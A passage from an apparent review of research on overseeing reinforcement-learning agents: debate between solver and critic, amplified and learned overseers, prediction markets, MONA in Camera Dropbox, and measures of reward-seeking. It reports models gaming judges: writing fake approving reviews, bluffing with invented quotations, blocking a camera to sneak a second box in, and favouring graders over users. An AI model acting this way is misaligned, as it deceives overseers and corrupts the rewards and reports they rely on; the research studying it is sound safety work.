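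SeekJudge doesn't probe the device, and that experiment lasted 75 training steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' test-writing experiment, open hacking took about 500 steps to appear. Steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent, but 75 steps is a short time for an agent to discover a strategy that it has to find by accident.

Wang and colleagues tracked VeriCUA's verdicts throughout an agent's training and found that VeriCUA attempted a probe in only 4.3% of them. The agent was therefore learning mostly from verdicts based only on its log. The verdicts disagreed with the scripts 18.6% of the time. Missed successes and undecided cases can account for only about 5 percentage points of this, so more than 13% of the verdicts must have rewarded runs that the scripts marked as failures. Some of those runs may have succeeded despite failing the scripts, but rewarding any that did fail gave the agent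 a judging error to exploit.

None of these studies both trained an agent for long against a judge that regularly probed the device and measured whether the agent was learning to deceive that judge. A longer run could show whether this happens if people examined a random sample of the accepted attempts, including anything the agent changed outside the task. They would also need to examine rejected attempts to see how often the judge turned down a strategy that worked.

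## Debate between a solver and a critic: the mathematics training experiment

When an agent proposes a proof or research plan, the judge has no device to check, as there is with a phone's settings, and must rely on arguments. An agent that supplies all the arguments will learn to supply convincing ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting a second agent argue back. The two agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. An agent that acts in many steps would need one debate per action.

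### How an opponent could help with a move the judge can't assess

One of their examples is close to Move 37. If a program stronger than any person recommends a Go move, a novice can't judge it directly. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for its best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends. Then the novice only has to count the score, without ever learning why the move was good.

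Most disputes don't end in a score, so the proposal depends on the broader claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a solver claims to have counted the prime numbers up to a million, and the judge can test only one number at a time. The solver must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic, who has to know where the mistake is, says which. The solver then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds the two are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test without having to find the mistake independently.

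An opponent also raises the standard that an argument has to meet. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a claim $q$, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts it. An unopposed solver and an opposed one win under these conditions:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1 \qquad\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Without a critic, the solver needs only an argument $x$ that persuades the judge, but with a critic, it needs one that persuades the judge whatever reply $y$ the critic makes. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go games with a limited number of turns. They call this an analogy because they don't expect trained models to argue perfectly.

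A good critic could supply the information that the overseer lacked in the earlier example of ten puzzling actions, where one discovery and nine exploits each got a reward of −0.8. If the critic exposes eight of the exploits but can't refute the discovery, only two puzzling actions remain, and the fair reward for each rises to 0. If it exposes the ninth exploit as well, the discovery earns the full +1. The overseer still doesn't understand the discovery, but has seen a capable critic fail to refute it.

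Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing them. The lying agent could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, unlike agents that argue in words, which can misreport almost anything.

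### Training one model to solve and to criticise

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate to train a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model's verdicts supply the reward. The model trained on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge.

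The same model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the written solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently.
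4. The solver's reward $r$ is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. In each training step, about half the examples trained the solver and the rest trained the critic.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They wanted to simulate tasks where nobody has such answers, and a future in which each generation of models is judged by the weaker one before it. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

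The judge can't run code or look anything up, so its reward isn't based on observed outcomes and resembles approval. Each solution is a single action, so the experiment tests whether an opponent can prevent single-step hacks, which MONA does not address.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic exists to make the reward more accurate. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney and would accept a critic that lied as long as the solver ended up giving correct answers.

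### Higher accuracy that lasts

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the same training without a critic. They also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, as an approximate ceiling for the other two. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with verified answers. To find how much of the gap debate closed, they divided its improvement by the largest improvement available:

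$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

The 45% figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its estimated range, 75.85%, the same two-point gain would close about 66% of the gap.

The more important difference is that after peaking, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak in runs with a critic but fell in runs without one, even as the reward in those runs kept rising. Developers who had no correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop a run without a critic at the right moment. Some of the difference may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of the training examples went to the solver.

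To see whether the judge was being fooled, the researchers tracked how well its verdicts agreed with the correct answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for verdicts no better than chance, and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong:

$$\text{MCC}=(h-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of all answers that are correct is $c$, and the share of all answers that the judge accepts is $a$.

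Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of them and rejects 24 of the 30 wrong answers has an MCC of 0.69. If the solver then becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 of the correct answers and reject only 6 of the wrong ones. The share of answers that earn reward would rise from 69% to 93%, but the MCC would fall to 0.33. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal hacking by either side. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

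### What the solver learned when nobody opposed it

The solver trained without a critic learned to sound authoritative, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and the critic, which its instructions mentioned although no critic took part. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

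In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and at lunch the secretary says that letter 8 is done. The solver had to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. It reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be in the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or might receive it at any point in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The solver then wrote imaginary reviews, including one that used the researchers' name for the critic, Bob: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. A real critic could have pointed out the mistake about letter 9 in one sentence.

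The same thing happens with other models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies that needed no critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than having it judge one solution at a time. Making the solver write in short numbered steps, which should have made mistakes easier to spot, lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

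### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other hacks. The critic learned two main kinds of attack. It pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

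In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach that limit. The critic explained in a short paragraph why it couldn't, and the judge checked this and rejected the answer. In another debate, the solver's answer was right, but the critic claimed that the solver's handling of a special case contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

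The critic's usual instructions told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm solutions that were correct. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a correct solution earned almost no reward, while attacking it might win a few votes. Critics told to present the strongest case against the solver ended up behaving the same way.

Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told it to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it complied at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It then learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. This is encouraging, but an instruction is easier to train away than a goal that a model has learned.

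The critic could also hack the judge, which favoured long answers. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver learns only from differences between the rewards its attempts receive, and if the critic nearly always wins, good and bad solutions both get almost no reward.

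Kenton and colleagues therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up. The researchers think that debate training probably leads to hacking of the judge unless something restricts the players. But a word limit may also make the critic less useful, because even 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake.

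Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic would first say that the solution appeared correct and then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, with the solver and the judge doing so well at the start that the critic had few real mistakes to find.

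The solver probably kept improving because a harsh judge can still rank solutions. If the critic's attacks take about the same number of votes from every solution, correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones. The attacks do harm when they work better against some correct solutions than others, and unfamiliar solutions could easily be more vulnerable.

### A weaker judge, and a chance to reply

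Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared the solver alone, the solver with the critic, and a longer debate in which the solver could answer the critique.

The unopposed solver quickly hacked this judge, with comments such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic helped, though much less than it had with the stronger judge. Adding the rebuttal helped more, and brought accuracy close to that of the original debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal hadn't improved on the simple debate with the stronger judge, which suggests that it matters most when the judge can't check a critique for itself.

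The critic relied mainly on bluffs to persuade the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. Its valid criticisms were almost always about copying errors. When the solver was allowed to reply, it also used bold type and capitals, and it accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with the rebuttal than without it. The researchers call this a tentative reason for optimism about longer debates, but admit that they had hoped for better behaviour from both sides.

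Allowing a rebuttal could reintroduce two-step hacks, because the final verdict would determine the reward for both the solver's first answer and its rebuttal. In principle, a solver could include an apparent mistake so that the critic attacks it, then win by explaining it away. MONA would remove that incentive by giving the first answer its own verdict before the rebuttal, but that verdict could not take the solver's defence into account.

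### When a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured both conditions without training any models. It used 976 competitive programming problems from a collection based on Code Contests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both solver and critic, and a weaker one judged.

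The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which the solver explains and defends its answer but has no opponent. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
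| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (within noise) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (within noise) |

The first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In all three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and changed the share of correct answers it rejected very little. An overseer would therefore reward bad work less often without penalizing good work much more often.

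A pairing's success depended on whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could by itself. The critic could do this in the three successful pairings. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had little to add. Critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone doesn't explain the difference.

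The judges also treated critics differently. Elasky and colleagues checked how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked anything out for themselves. With a critic present, the rate was 91–100% in the successful pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing, it fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge began summarising the arguments instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

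Even the better judges may have been deferring to the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that in the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which could explain some of the gap, but the researchers suspect that much of the judge's success came from "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right.

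Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the solver, whereas Kenton and colleagues rewarded theirs only for votes against the solver. In a discussion of the post, one reader objected that letting the critic agree makes the setup closer to a grader with an assistant than to a real debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Their experiment is better evidence of the value of a well-informed second opinion than of how a critic behaves when trained to win.

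The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs training. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, then imitated training by selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reduced or removed the drop. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no further difference.

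Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where debate against an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. This is probably because their solver had much longer to adapt. They also argue that tricks for fooling a judge carry over from one problem to another more easily than mathematical skill does, and a solver could learn tricks for beating a fixed critic in the same way. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that selecting the best of several answers to each problem can't show this, because nothing learned on one problem affects the next.

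### How a sound but strange move would fare

These studies measured whether answers and verdicts were correct, not novelty, so they provide only indirect evidence about unfamiliar strategies. Some of the results suggest that a good strategy could lose because it is unfamiliar.

The instructions to Kenton and colleagues' judge do this explicitly. A solver may use standard facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them, but if it cites a more advanced result without a complete proof, the judge must mark the solution incorrect. The judge decides which results count as advanced. Without this rule, a solver could win by citing theorems that don't exist, but the rule also means a correct answer can lose because the judge doesn't recognise the mathematics behind it.

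The critic's best strategy has a similar effect. Suppose that two correct solutions each skip one step, one in a textbook method and the other in a method that the judge has never seen. When the critic objects, the judge can fill the first gap from memory but may not be able to fill the second. If the textbook solution gets seven votes out of eight and the unfamiliar one gets three, their rewards are 0.875 and 0.375, and training favours the textbook method even though both answers are right. The solver could learn to spell out the unfamiliar step, since its first answer has no word limit. This would make the solution more legible, but the solver would have to write out a step that it could skip when using the textbook method.

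It may also be hard to persuade a judge of something true. Kenton and colleagues trained two more critics with access to the correct answers, this time against a frozen solver. The first was rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and learned to do so reasonably well. The second was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, which it could encourage by defending or attacking the solution, and it improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn which solutions were right, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to sway. A solver with a good but unfamiliar strategy would have to persuade the same judge.

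Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this problem. They worried that people might dismiss an argument because its conclusion contradicts what they already believe, and that strong arguments might depend on concepts the judge doesn't have. But if two debaters agree on a few statements about unfamiliar mathematical objects and disagree only about whether another follows from them, the judge can check the logic without knowing what the objects are. If a strategy instead depends on a new way of weighing evidence, the solver must first persuade the judge that it is sound, and Irving and colleagues concede that this might be impossible. They also suggest that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, which is close to the tradeoff Farquhar and colleagues accept with MONA.

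The Go example avoids these difficulties because the players show what a move is worth by playing out the game instead of arguing about it. The mathematics debates had at most three turns and no equivalent of playing out the game. For an action in a simulated environment, the two agents could take turns showing what might happen next, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and the reward would again depend on outcomes.

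If the critic were free to agree with the solver, it could endorse a strange move that it recognised as sound, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the judge would often accept the endorsement. But if training rewarded both agents whenever they agreed, they could learn to support each other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues reject a similar scheme for this reason and prefer to keep the agents opposed.

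Debate may also help good unfamiliar strategies. Without a critic, a solver that finds a valid new method gets no more reward than one that writes imaginary reviews of a wrong answer, and the imaginary reviews work on every problem. If a critic makes such tricks fail, real skill becomes the more reliable way to win. Kenton and colleagues think this may be why debate reached a higher peak, since a judge that is harder to fool lets the solver keep learning mathematics for longer before it turns to persuasion. A solver that keeps improving has more chances to find methods its judge wouldn't have thought of. Because the judge is instructed to assess only the final answer, it can accept an odd method that reaches the same answer.

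Debate might also help with Byrnes's example of an AI that proposes to buy a laser safety standard. The overseer can't tell whether the AI already knows what the standard says. A critic that is a copy of the same model probably does know, and would earn reward for stating the relevant limit. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations. This would make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge.

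Researchers could measure the balance between these effects with data like Kenton and colleagues'. They would take solutions with correct answers, ask mathematicians how unusual each method is, and compare the judge's votes with and without a critic. If the critic reduced votes for unusual solutions more than for ordinary ones of the same length and completeness, training with debate would discourage the solver from using unusual methods.

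## Handing judgement to a stronger or a trained overseer

A critic gives the overseer better arguments but doesn't improve the overseer's own judgement. Developers could instead strengthen the overseer by giving it more time and help or by training it to judge. An overseer that can work out the consequences of more strategies can approve more of them before anyone sees how they turn out.

### Amplifying the overseer

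In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person should judge tasks too large for one person with the help of several copies of the agent. One such task is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport, where a quick judgement could easily be wrong and evidence about how well a design works takes about ten years to arrive. The person can instead split the question among the copies. One compares the costs, another compares how well the designs serve passengers, and another looks for risks. Each of these questions can be split further, for example into finding similar projects and estimating what they cost. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements such as how much disruption to accept for a cheaper design.

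In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person answers questions with help from copies of the agent, and the agent is trained to give the team's answer by itself. The improved copies then help the person answer harder questions. At the start the agent answers at random, so the person works without useful help and the agent learns the simplest answers. After that, the agent can keep improving as long as the team does better than a single copy, even if ten copies together do only 10% better.

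They tested the cycle on five small puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule $\sigma$ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the agent has to say where item $x$ ends up after many moves. The program split each question in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)$$

To find where an item goes in 40 moves, the program queried the agent for where it goes in 20, then for where an item starting from there goes in another 20. The agent learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle. The puzzles measured correctness, not novelty, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up real problems. The agent also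 learned by imitating the team's answers, whereas the researchers expect that for many important tasks developers would instead turn the team's judgement into a reward.

Such a reward could credit some strategies that a lone overseer would refuse, such as the earlier action worth 3 to the overseer but 10 to the agent. The overseer could ask one copy of the agent what to do next and ask other copies to check the answer. If the copies found the follow-up move, the overseer could approve the action without trying it first. Amplification might also help with Byrnes's aeroplane designer, whose question to a bolt supplier makes sense only to someone who knows the design. Christiano and colleagues suggest dividing a question about a long document into smaller questions, each about a small part of it, so that nobody has to read the whole document.

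However, the overseer can credit a strategy only if it can establish the strategy's value by combining answers to smaller questions, and each answer adds another chance of error. If a judgement needs five correct answers and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all five are right only 77% of the time. Copies of the agent also share its blind spots. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA suggested using copies that think for longer as judges, so that the judges would improve as the agent did. Another commenter thought this would probably make sense unless the copies colluded.

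Go programs use a cycle similar to iterated amplification. A program searches through possible continuations to improve on its initial evaluation of a move, then learns from the results. The search can use the rules of Go to determine which positions are wins, but in iterated amplification the goal is defined only by how the person divides the questions and combines the answers. If the person overlooks an important question, the copies may never answer it.

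### A prediction market that approves a hack

The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on a result and the price reflects their combined expectations. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in the loan experiment, where the agent should have left the applicant's nationality out of a summary but learned to hint at it through its tone.

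Suppose the overseer opens a market on the score that the agent's loan decision will earn, and uses the price as the approval rating for the summary. Some traders compare many summaries, notice that Welsh applicants get warmer descriptions than English ones, and infer that the agent can work out nationality from the tone. They correctly expect a high score and bid up the price. Because traders earn money only for predicting the score, they have no financial reason to explain it. The overseer sees only the high price and approves the summary, so training reinforces the hints about nationality.

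The market would have done less harm if its traders had been less perceptive. A decision based on cash flow earns 0.4 on average, and one based on nationality earns 1. Traders who overlook the tone will price neutral and slanted summaries alike at 0.4, which gives the agent no reason to hint. Traders who understand the tone will price a neutral summary at 0.4 and a slanted one at up to 1, which rewards the agent for hinting.

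To state this generally, let $R$ be the score that the rest of the task will earn after action $a$, and let $M$ be the score the overseer would give if it understood everything that happened. An accurate price is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[M \mid a] + \mathbb{E}[R - M \mid a]$$

The overseer wants to reward only $\mathbb{E}[M \mid a]$, the action's expected merit. The last term is the extra score the action gains by exploiting mistakes in the measurement. It is zero for honest work and large for a hack, and a skilled forecaster includes all of it in the forecast. On average, a perfect forecast gives the agent exactly as much reward as ordinary RL would have passed back from later steps. Approval based on such a forecast therefore removes MONA's protection, even though it never depends on what actually happens.

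In Go, $R$ and $M$ are the same because winning is the only aim, so a market of strong enough players could safely have credited Move 37. Elsewhere, being good at predicting reward doesn't make a forecaster good at judging merit.

The overseer could ask the traders to forecast something closer to merit, such as the verdict of a thorough investigation, and then investigate a random sample of summaries. If the investigators changed the applicant's nationality and checked whether the decision changed too, traders who had noticed the slant would profit by betting against those summaries, which would expose the hack. But the investigators must know what to test, and with an unfamiliar strategy they often won't.

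Another reader of the post objected that people often can't interpret a market's price. Traders might also guess correctly that a strategy will succeed without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that using a prediction market means giving up the claim that individual people understand the agent's strategy. A market could therefore reward both discoveries and hacks that no single person can explain.

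### Training the evaluator on results

Another suggestion in the comments was to pair a strong model that isn't fully trusted with a weaker, trusted one. The strong model gives advice and earns reward when the weaker model approves of it, whether or not the advice works. The weaker model decides what to do and, unlike a fixed overseer, learns from the results which kinds of advice to follow.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, replied that the result depends on whether developers train the weaker model. If they train it to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model proposes, and will no longer limit what the stronger model can do. Shah called this "pretty fatal". If they leave it untrained, Shah thought they would probably lose the usual benefits of RL, but was less sure of this objection. Developers would also have to deploy the weaker model as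 the agent, whereas they can use MONA with their most capable model.

The proposer answered that a weaker model could not keep accepting all advice. If all advice earned the top reward, the strong model would have no incentive to give advice that worked, and would produce impressive-sounding nonsense. A weaker model aiming for good results could therefore reward only ideas whose success it could predict.

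Another commenter said that if training continued, the strong model would suggest exactly the actions that earned the most reward, and the weaker model would carry them out. The proposer accepted this for an extremely powerful evaluator that aimed only to maximise reward, but hoped light training would stop well short of producing one. An evaluator that still thought much like a person would favour ideas that people find brilliant once they see them over ideas that work for reasons no one can see. The commenter felt light training was safer than heavy training, "but not a lot safer", and wanted a theoretical reason to trust it. The proposer conceded that the idea might be only a backup in case MONA proved too limiting.

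The proposer's reply deals with nonsense but not with hacks. An evaluator that learns which advice will succeed by the task's own measure does the same job as the traders. In the loan task, it would learn that slanted summaries score higher and would start to reward the slant. It would be choosy, as the proposer predicted, but it would favour the hack. Light training helps only until the evaluator learns that the hack works.

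This objection applies to training on task success. Developers could instead train an overseer on examples of behaviour labelled good or bad, so that it learns to judge merit. Nathan Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, the third of the MONA paper's test environments.

### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues adapted the game Camera Dropbox from a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. The agent can push two boxes around a 4 by 4 grid, which has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera beyond the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole. The game ends when the camera detects a box going in.

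The agent is supposed to push only one box into the hole, but it earns 1 point for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. To earn both points, it can push one box in front of the camera, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the box that was blocking the view. The point for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and the game lasts at most 50, so the hack increases the agent's total reward whenever the agent can complete it. The hack is multi-step because blocking the camera earns nothing until the boxes go in.

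Farquhar and colleagues built an exact overseer from the reward they really wanted, which was 1 point for the first box and −1 for each further one. They computed the best strategy under that reward and used the value of each position under that strategy as the approval. With this approval, the agent trained with MONA learned to push in one box and stop. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had started out always hacking, so it doesn't work just by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

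They then added random errors to the overseer's approval. With noisier approval, an agent had to learn from rewards further ahead to solve the task reliably, which made the hack more likely. Very noisy approval was even worse than none at preventing the hack, although an agent with no approval had to look further ahead to learn the task at all.

### Heath's learned overseers

An exact overseer must already know the value of every position, which is possible in a tiny game but not in most real tasks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026, Heath replaced it with a pair of simple classifiers, whose predictions set the approval:

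$$r^A(s,a) = P(\text{intended} \mid s,a) - P(\text{hack} \mid s,a)$$

A prediction market would value the hack at almost 2 points, since two boxes go in. This overseer learned from labels that distinguish the hack from the intended behaviour, so it gives the hack negative approval if the classifiers are accurate.

| | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
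| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The figures for ordinary RL and exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath did not repeat those training runs, which lasted about a million steps, compared with 1,536 for Heath's best run. If a training step is one move in the game, as is usual with the software Heath used, Heath's best run covered about 31 full-length games.

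After only 1,536 steps of training, the agent could barely play. Its average score under the intended reward was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 that an agent would get by wandering around until time ran out. The hack also takes more skill than the intended behaviour, because the agent must position one box before pushing in the other. Showing that the learned overseer prevented hacking would require a comparison with ordinary RL over the same number of steps. If ordinary RL hadn't learned to hack by then either, the 0% hacking rate wouldn't be evidence that the overseer made a difference.

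The low rate of intended behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Heath notes that longer training might have raised the agent to the level of exact approval or brought the hack back. The classifiers may also have been too weak to teach the agent anything, since the best run's overseer learned from only 512 examples. Most settings were run only once, and the 11.9% is the best result from a range of settings, so some of it may be luck. The experiment provides a way to compare overseers, but it doesn't yet show that a learned overseer is either safe or incompetent.

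It also didn't measure novelty, and the game has no good strategy that an overseer could overlook. In a richer task, classifiers trained on familiar behaviour might rate an unfamiliar action about as likely to be intended as to be a hack. The action would then receive close to zero approval, even if it was a good new strategy.

### Which of a judge's flaws an agent finds first

A longer run would also have given Heath's agent more time to find mistakes in the classifiers. Every trained judge makes some mistakes, and developers would like to know before training starts which ones matter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. They found that they could predict which flaw the model would exploit first from how often it already produced the kind of answer the judge wrongly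 accepts and how often the judge accepted such answers. The product of these two frequencies is the rate at which the flaw earns reward.

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts another kind 30% of the time, and the model produces it once in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0009 for the first kind and 0.003 for the second, so training should find the second first, even though someone auditing the judge alone would have expected the first. In all twelve main runs where the model exploited the judge, it began with the flaw with the highest product.

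A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would exploit it. In one comparison, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often because it was more likely to accept certain bad answers. A stronger overseer can therefore be easier to hack. Blocking one flaw didn't solve the problem, because the model soon exploited another.

The model exploited its judge only on hard problems. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and if nearly all fail, the one that earns reward has a large effect on what the model learns. This complicates rewarding discoveries, because a new strategy would also be most valuable on hard problems.

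The same arithmetic can also be applied to discoveries, which Lyu and colleagues did not study. Suppose the model tries an excellent but unfamiliar method once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognises its merit 30% of the time. The product is 0.0003, a third of the rate for the rarer flaw in the example, so the model may learn to exploit the judge long before it earns much reward for the method.

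The study was limited to one small model, trained for 300 steps at a time. The model hardly ever produced the bad answers by itself, so the researchers first taught it to. Larger models may find kinds of flaws that nobody thought to check for.

### Agents that learn what their grader wants

An agent that learns it is being graded can try to work out what the grader likes, rather than stumbling on the grader's mistakes one at a time. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and measured it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, an agent that wants to please the grader will act the same way as one that wants to do what its developers intend.

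The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and the developers or users preferred the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other party and $f$ the style. The measure is

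$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

This gap is how often the model uses the style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, minus how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

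They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run for capability that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more. The balance among the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

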